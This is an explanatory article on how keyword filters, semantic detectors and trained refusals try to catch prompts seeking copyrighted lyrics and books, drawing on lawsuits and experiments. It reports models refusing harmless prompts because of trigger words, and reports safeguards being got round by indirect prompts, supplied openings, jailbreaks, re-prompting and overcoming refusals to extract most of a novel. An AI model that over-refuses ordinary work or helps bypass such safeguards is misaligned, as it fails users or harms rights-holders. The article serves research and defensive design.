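# Keyword filters and semantic detection of requests for copyrighted material in language models

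## What the safeguards protect and where they act

Companies that offer language models try to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or chapters of a novel. A keyword filter checks the user's prompt for particular words, names or phrase patterns. Semantic detection judges the prompt by its meaning, often with the help of another language model. Both aim to catch copyright-seeking requests, which are prompts meant to obtain protected material, however they are worded.

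The prompt "Give me the full lyrics of 'Eye of the Tiger'" is a direct request because it names the work and asks for its text. The prompt "Write out, line by line, what the band sings in the theme song of Rocky III" is an indirect request for the same words that uses neither the title nor the word "lyrics". A filter that looks for either term will stop the first prompt and pass the second. It will also stop a student who asks what the lyrics of "Eye of the Tiger" are about and needs only a paragraph of explanation. Refusing lawful requests like the student's is usually called overblocking.

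### Why a model can recite a song

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each round of predictions, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. This mostly teaches general patterns of language. But a popular song appears many times in the data, and memorizing a passage that always continues the same way is a very effective way to predict it. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed against Claude's developer Anthropic, lists several places where training data can pick up lyrics, including licensed lyric websites, pirated songbooks and YouTube captions.

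*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "memorization" to mean the encoding of specific training data in a model's weights. Researchers usually measure memorization by extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the data. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 exactly. Models are far from memorizing everything they train on. Even so, Ahmed and colleagues extracted long, near-verbatim stretches of in-copyright books from commercial systems with safeguards in place, though the amount varied greatly by system and by book.

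A language model does not store a song as a separate file that an engineer could simply delete. A provider can leave a work out of the training data, or accept that the model may have memorized it and add safeguards.

### What the law protects

Copyright covers a work's expression, such as its wording, but not its facts or ideas. A chatbot can therefore normally explain what a song is about, but printing all its verses may infringe copyright. Copyright also expires, and *Frankenstein* (1818) and *The Great Gatsby* (1925) are both in the public domain. Ahmed and colleagues released full comparisons of those two books with the copies they had extracted from a model.

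In the United States, the doctrine of fair use allows some copying of protected work without permission. The statute lists criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples of suitable purposes. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on its market. For language models, the question of fair use applies to both training and the models' answers. In June 2025 a federal judge held that training on copyrighted books was fair use but let claims over pirated copies proceed toward trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). The ruling largely leaves open whether the answers are fair use. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in the first two American cases to reach judgment brought no compelling evidence that the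 models could output copies of their books.

In Germany, by contrast, a Munich court found in GEMA v. OpenAI, brought by the German music rights society GEMA, that the memorized text inside a model and the text in its answers can both be infringing copies. The case matters for safeguards because simple prompts were enough to extract the text. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026. In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA again, against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges also considered the American fair use doctrine and still found infringement, and that their view of memorization contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. A provider that serves Germany, the United States and Britain therefore cannot assume that the same answer to a prompt will have the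 same legal status in each country.

### Four places to act

The Rocky III prompt passes four points at which a safeguard could stop it.

The first safeguard is the input filter, which runs outside the model and checks the prompt before the model answers. A keyword filter for titles and the word "lyrics" would let the prompt through. The input filter may instead be a guard model, which is trained to label prompts or answers by category of policy violation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes "classifiers" of this kind, which are versions of Claude prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. Several can run at once alongside a conversation. The description covers policy violations in general, not copyright.

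The prompt then reaches the model, which may decline it because developers rewarded refusals of certain requests during training. This behavior, called trained refusal, is learned, so there is no list of forbidden titles to inspect. The same kind of training can also teach a model to supply copyrighted text. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music allege that, in one fine-tuning record, a human reviewer chose an answer from Anthropic's model that gave the lyrics to Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah" verbatim over one with inaccurate lyrics.

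A safeguard can still intervene after the model starts to answer. The model writes one token at a time, choosing from a ranking of likely continuations. A program can compare the last few words with an index of protected texts and rule out any token that would extend a copied run past a set length, so the model has to choose a different one. However, a song with one word changed in every line may never reach that limit. Providers can also use looser methods, such as what Anthropic calls "response steering", which adjusts how Claude interprets and responds to a prompt once a classifier has flagged a problem.

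The output filter acts last, checking the answer before the user gets it. The wording of the prompt no longer matters at this stage, because the filter can compare the answer itself with known works. In *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error*, Anthropic attributes these errors mostly to its efforts to keep Claude from regurgitating existing material, and acknowledges that they also affect users who weren't seeking such material. A filter that makes these comparisons needs reference material, which may be what Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music have in mind when they allege that Anthropic used pirated books in connection with its guardrails (their word for safeguards), though they do not explain how.

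An outsider who receives a refusal often cannot tell which of the four produced it. Most experiments therefore measure the system as a whole.

### How to measure a refusal and a copy

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a system declines to answer. It is a poor measure of a detector on its own, because a system that refused everything would score 100 percent. To judge a detector, researchers must first sort the prompts by whether they request copyrighted material. The true-positive rate is the share of requests for copyrighted material that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other requests that it flags.

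A detector's false-positive rate matters more when few prompts are requests for protected text. In an invented example, one prompt in a thousand is such a request, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Out of a million prompts, it catches 800 of the 1,000 requests for protected text. It also flags 49,950 other prompts, so about 98 of every 100 flags are false positives.

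Two further measures compare an answer with the original text. The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of words that appears in both. Ahmed and colleagues divide its length by the length of the original passage:

$$s(T,R) = \frac{\text{longest}(T,R)}{|T|}$$

Here $T$ is the original passage, $R$ is the model's response, and $|T|$ is the number of words in $T$. If the original is "the lamp in the hall burned low until the morning", which has ten words, and a model writes "bright" in place of "low", the longest shared run is "the lamp in the hall burned". That run has six words, so the score is 0.6.

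ROUGE-L, a measure first devised for grading automatic summaries, instead uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. In the example, nine of the ten words in the original match (recall), as do nine of the ten in the response (precision), so the combined score is 0.9. ROUGE-L is therefore better at catching lightly edited lyrics, but common words that two unrelated texts happen to share can also raise the score.

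Neither score determines whether a copy is lawful. A perfect copy of *Frankenstein* scores 1 but does not infringe copyright. Copying even a small part of a work can still infringe. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) cites Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises, in which the Supreme Court held that copying 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000 (less than 0.15 percent) was not fair use.

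### The music publishers against Anthropic

The safeguards have become evidence in Concord v. Anthropic. Three groups of music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of 500 songs and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party while the case is pending. The two sides settled one part of that request, and Judge Eumi Lee signed their agreement on 2 January 2025.

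Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails and consistently apply guardrails "on text input and output" to new models. It may change the guardrails if this does not "materially diminish" their efficacy. If the guardrails fail to block lyrics, the publishers can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and reply in writing, even if only to say that it will not act.

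The order doesn't describe how the guardrails work, and Tech Policy Press' *What Anthropic's deal with music publishers does and doesn't do* said they remained a mystery. The order also doesn't set a refusal rate or a similarity score, so it is hard to see how a court would establish that the guardrails had become less effective.

Guardrails can also help support a legal claim against the company that builds them. The publishers accused Anthropic of contributory infringement, which makes a company answerable for its users' copying. Anthropic objected that they had not shown it knew of any specific infringement, but Judge Lee allowed the claim to proceed on 6 October 2025. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*, the publishers alleged that the guardrails detected users' requests for lyrics and that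 Anthropic received a notice each time. On those allegations, Lee wrote, Anthropic "had actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement". The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, also bases this knowledge on the analysis of prompts and outputs.

The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss and had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish what the guardrails recorded. Under its reasoning, the company still has an awkward incentive, because a detector that recognised indirect requests would flag more of them and so give the company more knowledge that could count against it.

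Both sides have since asked Lee to decide central questions without a trial. Concord Music Group and the other publishers say that Claude gave verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics for all 499 songs now in the suit when their investigators asked directly, and that it also reproduced lyrics in response to "dozens of indirect requests and prompts for derivative works". Anthropic argues that training on lyrics is fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyric outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The publishers answer that some users got lyrics they had never requested.

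At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Judge Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that nine days later the judge complained about not getting clear answers on the categories of output at issue. The motions were still undecided at that point.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music filed their own suit on 28 August 2026, against Anthropic and two of its founders. They allege that users can get around the guardrails by "re-prompting", or asking again for the same content. They also allege that Claude often adds the lyrics when a user asks for a song's chords, whether or not the prompt mentions lyrics. A keyword filter could at least match the song's title in such a prompt. Their most far-reaching allegation is that Claude copies lines from existing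 songs when a user asks for a new song on some topic, without naming any existing song or artist. None of this has been proved in court. If the last allegation is right, an input filter has nothing to detect in such a prompt, and only a safeguard that acts during or after generation could stop the copying.

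## How keyword filters work and why they miss indirect requests

Large providers seldom say whether they use keyword filters, but several companies publish manuals for filters that a business can place between its users and a language model. Those filters serve general purposes, such as keeping a chatbot from discussing competitors. A filter for requests for lyrics or book chapters could work the same way with different keyword lists.

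### From prompt to block

Suppose a user types "Give me the full LYRICS of 'Eye of the Tiger'!" The filter first normalises the prompt, putting it into a standard form so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. Lowercasing it and removing punctuation gives "give me the full lyrics of eye of the tiger". Filters differ in how much they normalise. The one described in *Denied words*, a help page for people who build chatbots, ignores case and punctuation. SafeLLM's *L1* also allows for characters that look alike. The filter in Cloud APIM's *Prompt contains guardrail* is case-sensitive, so it treats "Lyrics" and "lyrics" as different words.

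The filter then searches the prompt for the titles and names on its list. Its designers must decide whether an entry can match part of a word. PromptGate's *Keyword Blocklist* allows this, so the title of Adele's song "Hello" would match every prompt that mentions *Othello*. The filter from LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to language models, matches single-word entries only against whole words. This avoids the match with *Othello*, but the entry would still match every prompt that uses "hello" as a greeting.

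A title alone is therefore weak evidence. A filter can also search for wording that suggests a request for the text itself, such as "lyrics", "full text" or "verbatim". An operator can enter these phrases literally or write a regular expression, a single pattern that matches several phrases, such as "full text", "full lyrics" and "complete lyrics". The filter in API7's *Configure Keyword Guardrails* accepts both, but it checks each message separately, so a pattern cannot match text split across two messages. If a user names a song in one message and asks for "the lyrics" in the next, neither message contains both the title and the phrase. Joining the messages first, as PromptGate does, would put both in the same text, but it would also pair a title with the word "lyrics" from an unrelated question earlier in the conversation.

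A rule then turns the matches into a decision. Cloud APIM lets the operator test whether a message contains all the listed values, at least one of them, or none. A copyright filter could require both a listed title and a listed request phrase. In LiteLLM, each keyword can have a severity, the operator chooses the severity at which blocking starts, and a category can include exception phrases.

Finally, the filter acts on any match. PromptGate's filter stops at the first match, rejects the request and names the matched word in the error message. API7's filter also rejects the prompt before it reaches the model, but it has a monitor mode that records matches and lets the prompts through. Operators can use this mode to see how many lawful prompts a new rule would block before they enforce it.

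These checks take very little time. PromptGate estimates about 10 microseconds to check a typical prompt against 100 entries, and LiteLLM's filter runs locally without calling any outside service. Semantic detection takes longer. The version in API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* sends the text to a second model for every check.

A keyword filter also gives the same prompt the same decision every time, and the matched entries explain that decision completely. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, point out that keyword rules can be more useful than statistical classifiers even when the rules make more mistakes, because people can see what caused a mistake and fix it by editing the list. However, PromptGate warns that telling the user which word matched gives away part of the list.

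GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code, came with such a list. According to NYU's *Banned*, the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt found that it held 1,170 words, stored in scrambled form, and that it applied to both the programmer's input and Copilot's output. He called it "really just a list of bad words", but along with offensive terms it included "Israel", "liberal" and "socialist". TechRecipe reports that another entry was q_rsqrt, a function in the video game Quake III Arena, and that Copilot had drawn copyright complaints for completing that function soon after the product's release. GitHub may have added the name because of those complaints. If so, the entry was a one-word copyright filter that could recognise the function's name but not the copied code.

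### Ten prompts through one filter

Suppose a filter has a list of three titles, "Eye of the Tiger", *The Hunger Games* and *Frankenstein*, and a list of three request phrases, "lyrics", "full text" and "verbatim". It flags any prompt that contains at least one entry from each list. It receives ten prompts, and five seek copyrighted text.

| Prompt | Seeks protected text | Listed title | Request phrase | Flagged |
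|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give me the full lyrics of "Eye of the Tiger". | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Print chapter one of *The Hunger Games* verbatim. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carry on from this line: (a song's opening line) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Write out, line by line, what the band sings in the theme song of Rocky III. | Yes | No | No | No |
| Écris toutes les paroles de « Eye of the Tiger ». | Yes | Yes | No | No |
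| Who owns the rights to the lyrics of "Eye of the Tiger"? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give me the full text of the first letter in *Frankenstein*. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who sings the theme song of Rocky III? | No | No | No | No |
| Help me write lyrics for my sister's wedding. | No | No | Yes | No |
| Is *The Hunger Games* suitable for a ten-year-old? | No | Yes | No | No |

The filter flags two of the five copyright-seeking requests and two of the five lawful prompts, so its true-positive and false-positive rates are both 40 percent. A program that flagged 40 percent of prompts at random would do equally well on average.

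The filter misses these three prompts for different reasons. In the third, the user gives part of the song instead of its name. In the fourth, the user identifies the song through the film. In the fifth, the user gives the title but asks for the "paroles", the French word for lyrics, and the list has only the English word. PromptGate acknowledges this last limit and advises against using its filter for several languages unless the operator lists the equivalent words in each.

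In real traffic the false-positive rate would be far lower, because most prompts have nothing to do with songs or novels. The true-positive rate would depend on how many people ask directly. Ten hand-picked prompts aren't enough to estimate either rate, but they show how both change when the operator edits the filter. Each edit below starts from the original filter.

| Change to the filter | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
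|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Remove "lyrics" | 20% | 20% |
| Remove *Frankenstein* | 40% | 20% |
| Add "Rocky III", "sings" and "paroles" | 80% | 60% |
| Flag a match from either list | 60% | 80% |

Removing "lyrics" lets through both the question about who owns the song and the request for its full lyrics. The three additions catch the description and the French request, but "Rocky III" and "sings" also appear in the harmless question about who performs the theme song. "Paroles" causes no false positive here only because none of the lawful prompts is in French. In practice, the filter would also flag someone who asked in French who wrote the words to "Eye of the Tiger". Accepting a match from either list does worst, because it blocks the wedding song and the parent's question about *The Hunger Games*.

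Removing *Frankenstein* from the list is the only change that improves one rate without worsening the other. The novel is in the public domain, so its entry could only produce false positives. But to make that correction, the operator has to know the copyright status of every work on the list, and prompts don't include that information.

Every version of the filter misses the request to continue a song. To catch it, the operator would have to list the opening line, other lines from that song, and lines from every other song worth protecting. The filter would then also flag people who remembered a line and wanted to know where it came from.

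### Many wordings for one purpose, many purposes for one wording

People vary widely in the words they choose for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously used for objects in five areas of computing, in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A designer who listed only their own preferred term would therefore miss the first choice of more than four in five users.

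A longer list helps, but the people compiling it will not think of every relevant keyword. King and colleagues asked 43 people, mostly political science students, to imagine 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare" and to list keywords that would pick out the ones about Obamacare, the American health insurance law. The median participant listed eight. Together they listed 149 different words, 66 percent of which were each listed by only one person. In a second test, about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, the figure was 59 percent.

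The participants would have recognised most of the words they left out. King and colleagues argue that people are bad at recalling keywords but good at judging them, so they propose software that finds candidate keywords in existing text for a person to accept or reject. A provider could run similar software on logged prompts. The list would still need constant updating, because vocabulary changes even when nobody is trying to avoid a filter. After the marathon bombings, many people in Boston switched from the hashtag #BostonBombings to #BostonStrong, and anyone following only the first missed later parts of the conversation.

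Requests for a particular song probably vary less than posts about a health care law, because many users will give the title. A keyword filter handles these direct requests best. Requests vary more when users don't know the title, remember only a line, or avoid the title on purpose. Similarly, most of the image generators in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) refused prompts that named a protected character or logo much more often than prompts that described it.

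The reverse problem is that the same wording can serve different purposes. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) includes two Italian test prompts about Adriano Celentano's song "Azzurro". One asks for all the words, to print for karaoke, and the other asks how the song was composed and became a success. A list of titles cannot separate the two prompts, but a list of request phrases might, because only the first asks for the words.

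In the ten-prompt example even that fails. The request for the lyrics of "Eye of the Tiger" and the question about who owns them match exactly the same entries. If $m(p)$ is the set of list entries found in prompt $p$, the filter's decision is some function $f$ of that set alone:

$$m(p_1) = m(p_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(m(p_1)) = f(m(p_2))$$

The two prompts get the same decision no matter how the operator combines the matches. The operator can separate them only by adding new entries, such as an exception for prompts that contain "who owns the rights". But a user can ask who owns a song and request its lyrics in the same prompt, and the exception would then let the request for copyrighted lyrics through. New entries can fix particular mistakes, but each introduces its own ambiguity.

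### The same weakness in trained refusals

A model with no filter around it can also depend too heavily on wording. Developers train models to refuse by pairing unacceptable prompts with refusals, but these examples do not mark which part of the prompt made it unacceptable. If most of the refused prompts about songs contain a title and the word "lyrics", the model can learn to refuse when it encounters those words, whatever the user wants, and may fail to refuse when they are absent.

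Providers seldom publish their refusal training for copyright, so the best evidence comes from experiments with dangerous requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove the harm from dangerous training prompts while keeping as much of the rest as possible. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help getting documents out of one "legally and securely". GPT-4o then reworded each harmless version at three levels, each further from the original. At the third level, the prompt no longer mentioned the filing cabinet and asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

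Xue and colleagues tested these harmless prompts on a version of Meta's Llama 3 model that rarely refused anything. They then trained it on refusals of the dangerous prompts, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary ones. Its refusal rate for the versions closest to the dangerous prompts rose from 3.6 percent before this training to 71.4 percent after it. At the three levels of rewording, the rates after training were 70.6, 64.3 and 45.4 percent.

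The decline in refusals was welcome here because every prompt was harmless, but it could be a problem for copyright. An indirect request for lyrics is also some distance from the direct requests that a model may have learned to refuse, and if refusals fade with distance, the model is more likely to answer it. This is an inference, since Xue and colleagues did not test copyright, and their later rewordings removed details as well as changed words. Their first level of rewording, which kept the main details, lowered refusals by less than one percentage point, so a trained refusal can evidently survive a light paraphrase that would defeat an exact word list.

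Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show more directly how a model can learn to associate refusal with a word. They trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful prompts. Each version had its own keyword: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". When a training prompt contained that keyword, the answer began with a stock refusal. The other answers explained what was wrong with the request without formally declining it. They then tested each version on harmless prompts, such as ones about shooting a photograph, with 50 prompts for each keyword.

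The version with the stock refusal attached to "shoot" answered 72 percent of the harmless "shoot" prompts, while the other four versions answered 88 to 90 percent. The results for "money" are less clear. A model trained without any stock refusals answered 60 percent of the "money" prompts, the version trained to refuse on that word answered 36 percent, and the other four answered 42 percent. Most of the drop from 60 percent was therefore not caused by attaching the refusal to "money".

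Models better distinguished safe prompts from dangerous ones when their training answers left out the stock refusal and gave only reasons. When the training answers combined a stock refusal with reasons, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 39 percent of one set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. It answered 71 percent with reasons alone, and 80 percent when the reasons named the specific act the user had asked about. Compliance with one set of malicious prompts also rose, from 2 percent to 6 and 5 percent respectively. Kim and Kim did not try a comparable approach to copyright, which would train the model on answers explaining that the user wants the protected words of a song, rather than on a stock apology that follows every mention of lyrics.

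Changing even one word can affect whether a model refuses a request. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that eight open-weight models had refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points. Since the requests kept their meaning, this difference suggests that the models were not judging meaning alone. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may be less sensitive to such changes.

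Trained refusals have an advantage over word lists in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government institutes of two open-weight models in ten languages. Safety in the other languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English level, and in most languages the safeguards against intellectual property violations were the strongest of the five kinds tested. An English word list would have missed many of those prompts. However, the intellectual property category also includes plagiarism and software piracy, so the result does not establish how well the models recognise requests for lyrics.

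*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers weakened an internal model feature linked to copyright refusals and had Claude judge how likely the resulting answers were to be refusals. The sample prompts include requests for the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a few lines of "Bohemian Rhapsody" and the first line of *The Great Gatsby*. These prompts all name the work, so they cannot show whether the feature also responds when a user describes a song or supplies a line to continue.

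## Direct and indirect requests for text: what the experiments found

If a safeguard depends on wording, a system that refuses to print a named song should refuse less often when the user only quotes the song's opening. *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) was the first clear comparison of these two kinds of request, and covered eight language models, all since superseded.

### The same works requested in two ways

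Liu and colleagues collected the first 1,000 words of 50 best-selling books that are under copyright in most countries, and the lyrics of the 100 most-streamed songs on Spotify. They chose famous works because developers had probably trained their models on them. They also collected public-domain books and poems to measure overblocking.

For the direct request, the researchers named the work and its author and asked for the first 100 words of the book or the lyrics of the song. For the indirect request, they sent only the first 50 words of the work, with no title, question or instruction. They compared each answer with the original, leaving out the 50 words they had supplied.

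The table shows results for five of the models. The "copied run" is the longest common substring, averaged over all the books or songs.

| Model | Material | Refused, direct request | Refused, opening only | Copied run, direct request | Copied run, opening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Books | 98% | 0% | 2.0 words | 8.7 words |
| GPT-4o | Lyrics | 100% | 17% | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Books | 100% | 50% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
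| Claude 3 Haiku | Lyrics | 100% | 74% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Books | 18% | 2% | 17.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Lyrics | 95% | 1% | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Books | 0% | 0% | 10.4 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lyrics | 2% | 3% | 12.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Books | 8% | 2% | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Lyrics | 6% | 0% | 8.4 | 13.2 |

GPT-4o refused requests for 49 of the 50 books when the researchers asked for them by name, and for none when they gave it only the opening. With the same change, Claude 3 Haiku went from refusing every book to refusing half of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo went from refusing 95 of the 100 songs to refusing one. The other models seldom refused either kind of request.

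Liu and colleagues also combined the direct request with 76 "jailbreak" prompts, wordings devised to get around safeguards. GPT-4o still refused 91 percent of these requests for books. A few jailbreaks worked very well, but on average they lowered refusals far less than sending the opening of the book did.

A bare passage omits the instruction as well as the title, so the model has nothing definite to refuse. It might continue the text, identify the book or ask what the user wants, and none of these is a refusal. The missing instruction, rather than the missing title, probably explains some of the fall in GPT-4o's refusal rate from 98 percent to zero. A cleaner experiment would keep the instruction and replace only the title, for example by asking for the first 100 words of "the novel about a boy who finds out on his eleventh birthday that he is a wizard". *SHIELD* did not include prompts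 of this kind.

### Fewer refusals without more copying

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer requests for books when given only the opening (an indirect request) than when asked directly, but its average copied run also fell from 17.8 words to 4.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused almost nothing in either case and also copied less when given only the opening. Five of the eight models copied shorter runs from books under the indirect request, while five copied longer runs from lyrics.

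Part of the difference for books may come from how the researchers scored the answers. A direct request starts at the first word of the book, and many websites quote famous first lines. The indirect request supplied those lines, so scoring began at word 51, where a model is less likely to have memorized the text. In contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on ROUGE-L, which allows gaps between matching words, rose from 0.07 to 0.11. But the direct request asked for only 100 words and the researchers compared the answer with up to 1,000, so even a perfect answer would have scored low.

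Most of the average runs are also too short to establish that a model was reproducing memorized text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the field's usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Shorter matches can be coincidences. For example, a refusal would share an average run of roughly two words with any page of English.

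The longest runs are better evidence. GPT-4o never copied more than 17 consecutive words of a book when asked directly, but it copied 119 words of one book when given the opening. Its average run over the 50 books was then 8.7 words, so it can have passed the 37-word mark for at most nine of them. It no longer refused for any of the 50. The effect was larger for a separate group of 20 books that are under copyright in some countries but not others, where GPT-4o's average run rose from 11 words to 38.

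*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also suggests that refusing to reproduce a text is separate from remembering it. When the researchers strengthened a copyright-refusal feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened the feature, the model tried to write out protected works but mostly made up the text. Weakening it also made the answers much less coherent, so the model may have remembered more of the text than it produced.

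### Continuing a novel from its first sentence

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial systems the first sentence or two of a book and asked them to continue it verbatim, as in the original work. The prompt named no title or author. The example filter with three titles and three request phrases would have matched "verbatim" but no title, so it would have let the prompt through, even though its purpose would be clear to a human reader.

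Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. The researchers then repeatedly asked them to continue, without supplying any more of the book, and recovered 76.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini and 70.3 percent from Grok. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book, so coincidence can't explain these figures. The longest passage from Gemini had 9,070 words. The run cost $2.44 for Gemini and $8.16 for Grok.

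Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but the researchers overcame these refusals. They recovered 95.8 percent of the novel from Claude, more than from either system that had complied at once. They recovered only 4 percent from GPT-4.1, because it refused again at the end of the first chapter. A refusal therefore did not indicate how much text the model could produce.

Gemini complied but still had a safeguard. In early runs, it stopped after a number of continuations and returned an empty answer with a link to documentation about the recitation of copyrighted material. The researchers found settings that mostly avoided this. Any check on the prompt had let it through, but a later check, apparently on the answer, caught some of the copying.

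*Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy target. Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen books. An earlier study had found that another model had memorized most of them heavily, yet most runs recovered no more than 10 percent of the text. None of the four systems could accurately continue even the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel. They also failed, as expected, on a novel published after their training data ended. The 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok still amounts to about 3,700 words. The settings differed from system to system, and the researchers mostly reported the run that recovered the most text, so the percentages can't be used to rank the systems by risk.

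The study did not pair these prompts with direct requests for the same books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 refuse to produce long verbatim excerpts when asked directly. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused a direct request for a book's text but complied with an indirect one. However, different researchers ran the two experiments, perhaps with different settings. Cooper, who worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, disputes the main finding of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which concerns what models recite after further training.

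### When the prompt contains a copyright notice

In these experiments, the indirect request removed wording that might have alerted the system. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried the reverse in *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* and put a plain warning into the prompt. They pasted in passages from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation, then told the model to repeat, extract part of, paraphrase or translate them. Some passages kept their original copyright notice, some carried only the words "All Rights Reserved", and some had no notice.

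Five of the six models copied about the same amount whichever notice the passage carried. GPT-4 Turbo copied somewhat less when there was a notice, and less still when it was the detailed original. GPT-4 Turbo refused 53 percent of requests to repeat a passage, 19 percent of requests to translate one, 5 percent of requests to extract part of one, and none of the requests to paraphrase one. The highest refusal rate among the other models was 22 percent, for Llama 3 70B on repetition.

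Xu, Li and colleagues also changed the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo copied less when they inserted the word "copyrighted" before "paragraph", and less still when they added a warning not to follow instructions that involve copyrighted content. So the model could respond to copyright vocabulary, but the user's instruction may have influenced it more than a copyright notice in a pasted document.

In a later study, *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used pictures of text to test 12 vision-language models, which accept images as well as words, on the same four tasks. They put the notice either in the image or in the accompanying text. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models when the notice was the work's own, averaged over the four tasks.

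| Model | No notice | Notice in the text | Notice in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 73% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 29% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 | 7% | 28% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1% | 4% | 1% |

Claude 3.7 responded most to the notice but still complied with most requests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues concluded that 11 of the 12 models struggled to recognise and respect copyrighted material. A keyword filter could have found "©" or "All Rights Reserved", at least in the text, but the models mostly complied with requests that included these notices.

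GPT-4o was the only model that refused often. When the prompt included no notice, it refused 91 percent of requests to repeat a passage and 95 percent of requests to translate one, but only 8 percent of requests to paraphrase. In *SHIELD*, it refused none of the book openings that came without an instruction. The two studies used different material, presented it differently, and may have tested different versions of GPT-4o, but the results suggest that GPT-4o reacted more to the user's instruction than to the passage itself.

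*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tests more recent models, but on choosing images rather than writing out text. The researchers asked AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, to pick pictures for commercial web pages, merchandise and slide decks. Half the pictures were in the public domain and half came from a commercial photo library. The two kinds looked alike, and the agent could tell them apart only by opening a file containing the copyright notice.

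On the web page task, Claude 4.5 Opus picked a restricted picture in 38 percent of runs when the user did not mention copyright, 20 percent when a hurried user told it not to worry about licences, and 11 percent when the user asked it to respect intellectual property. All seven commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were more careful when the user dismissed copyright than when the user did not mention it. The four open-weight models and the human participants were less careful.

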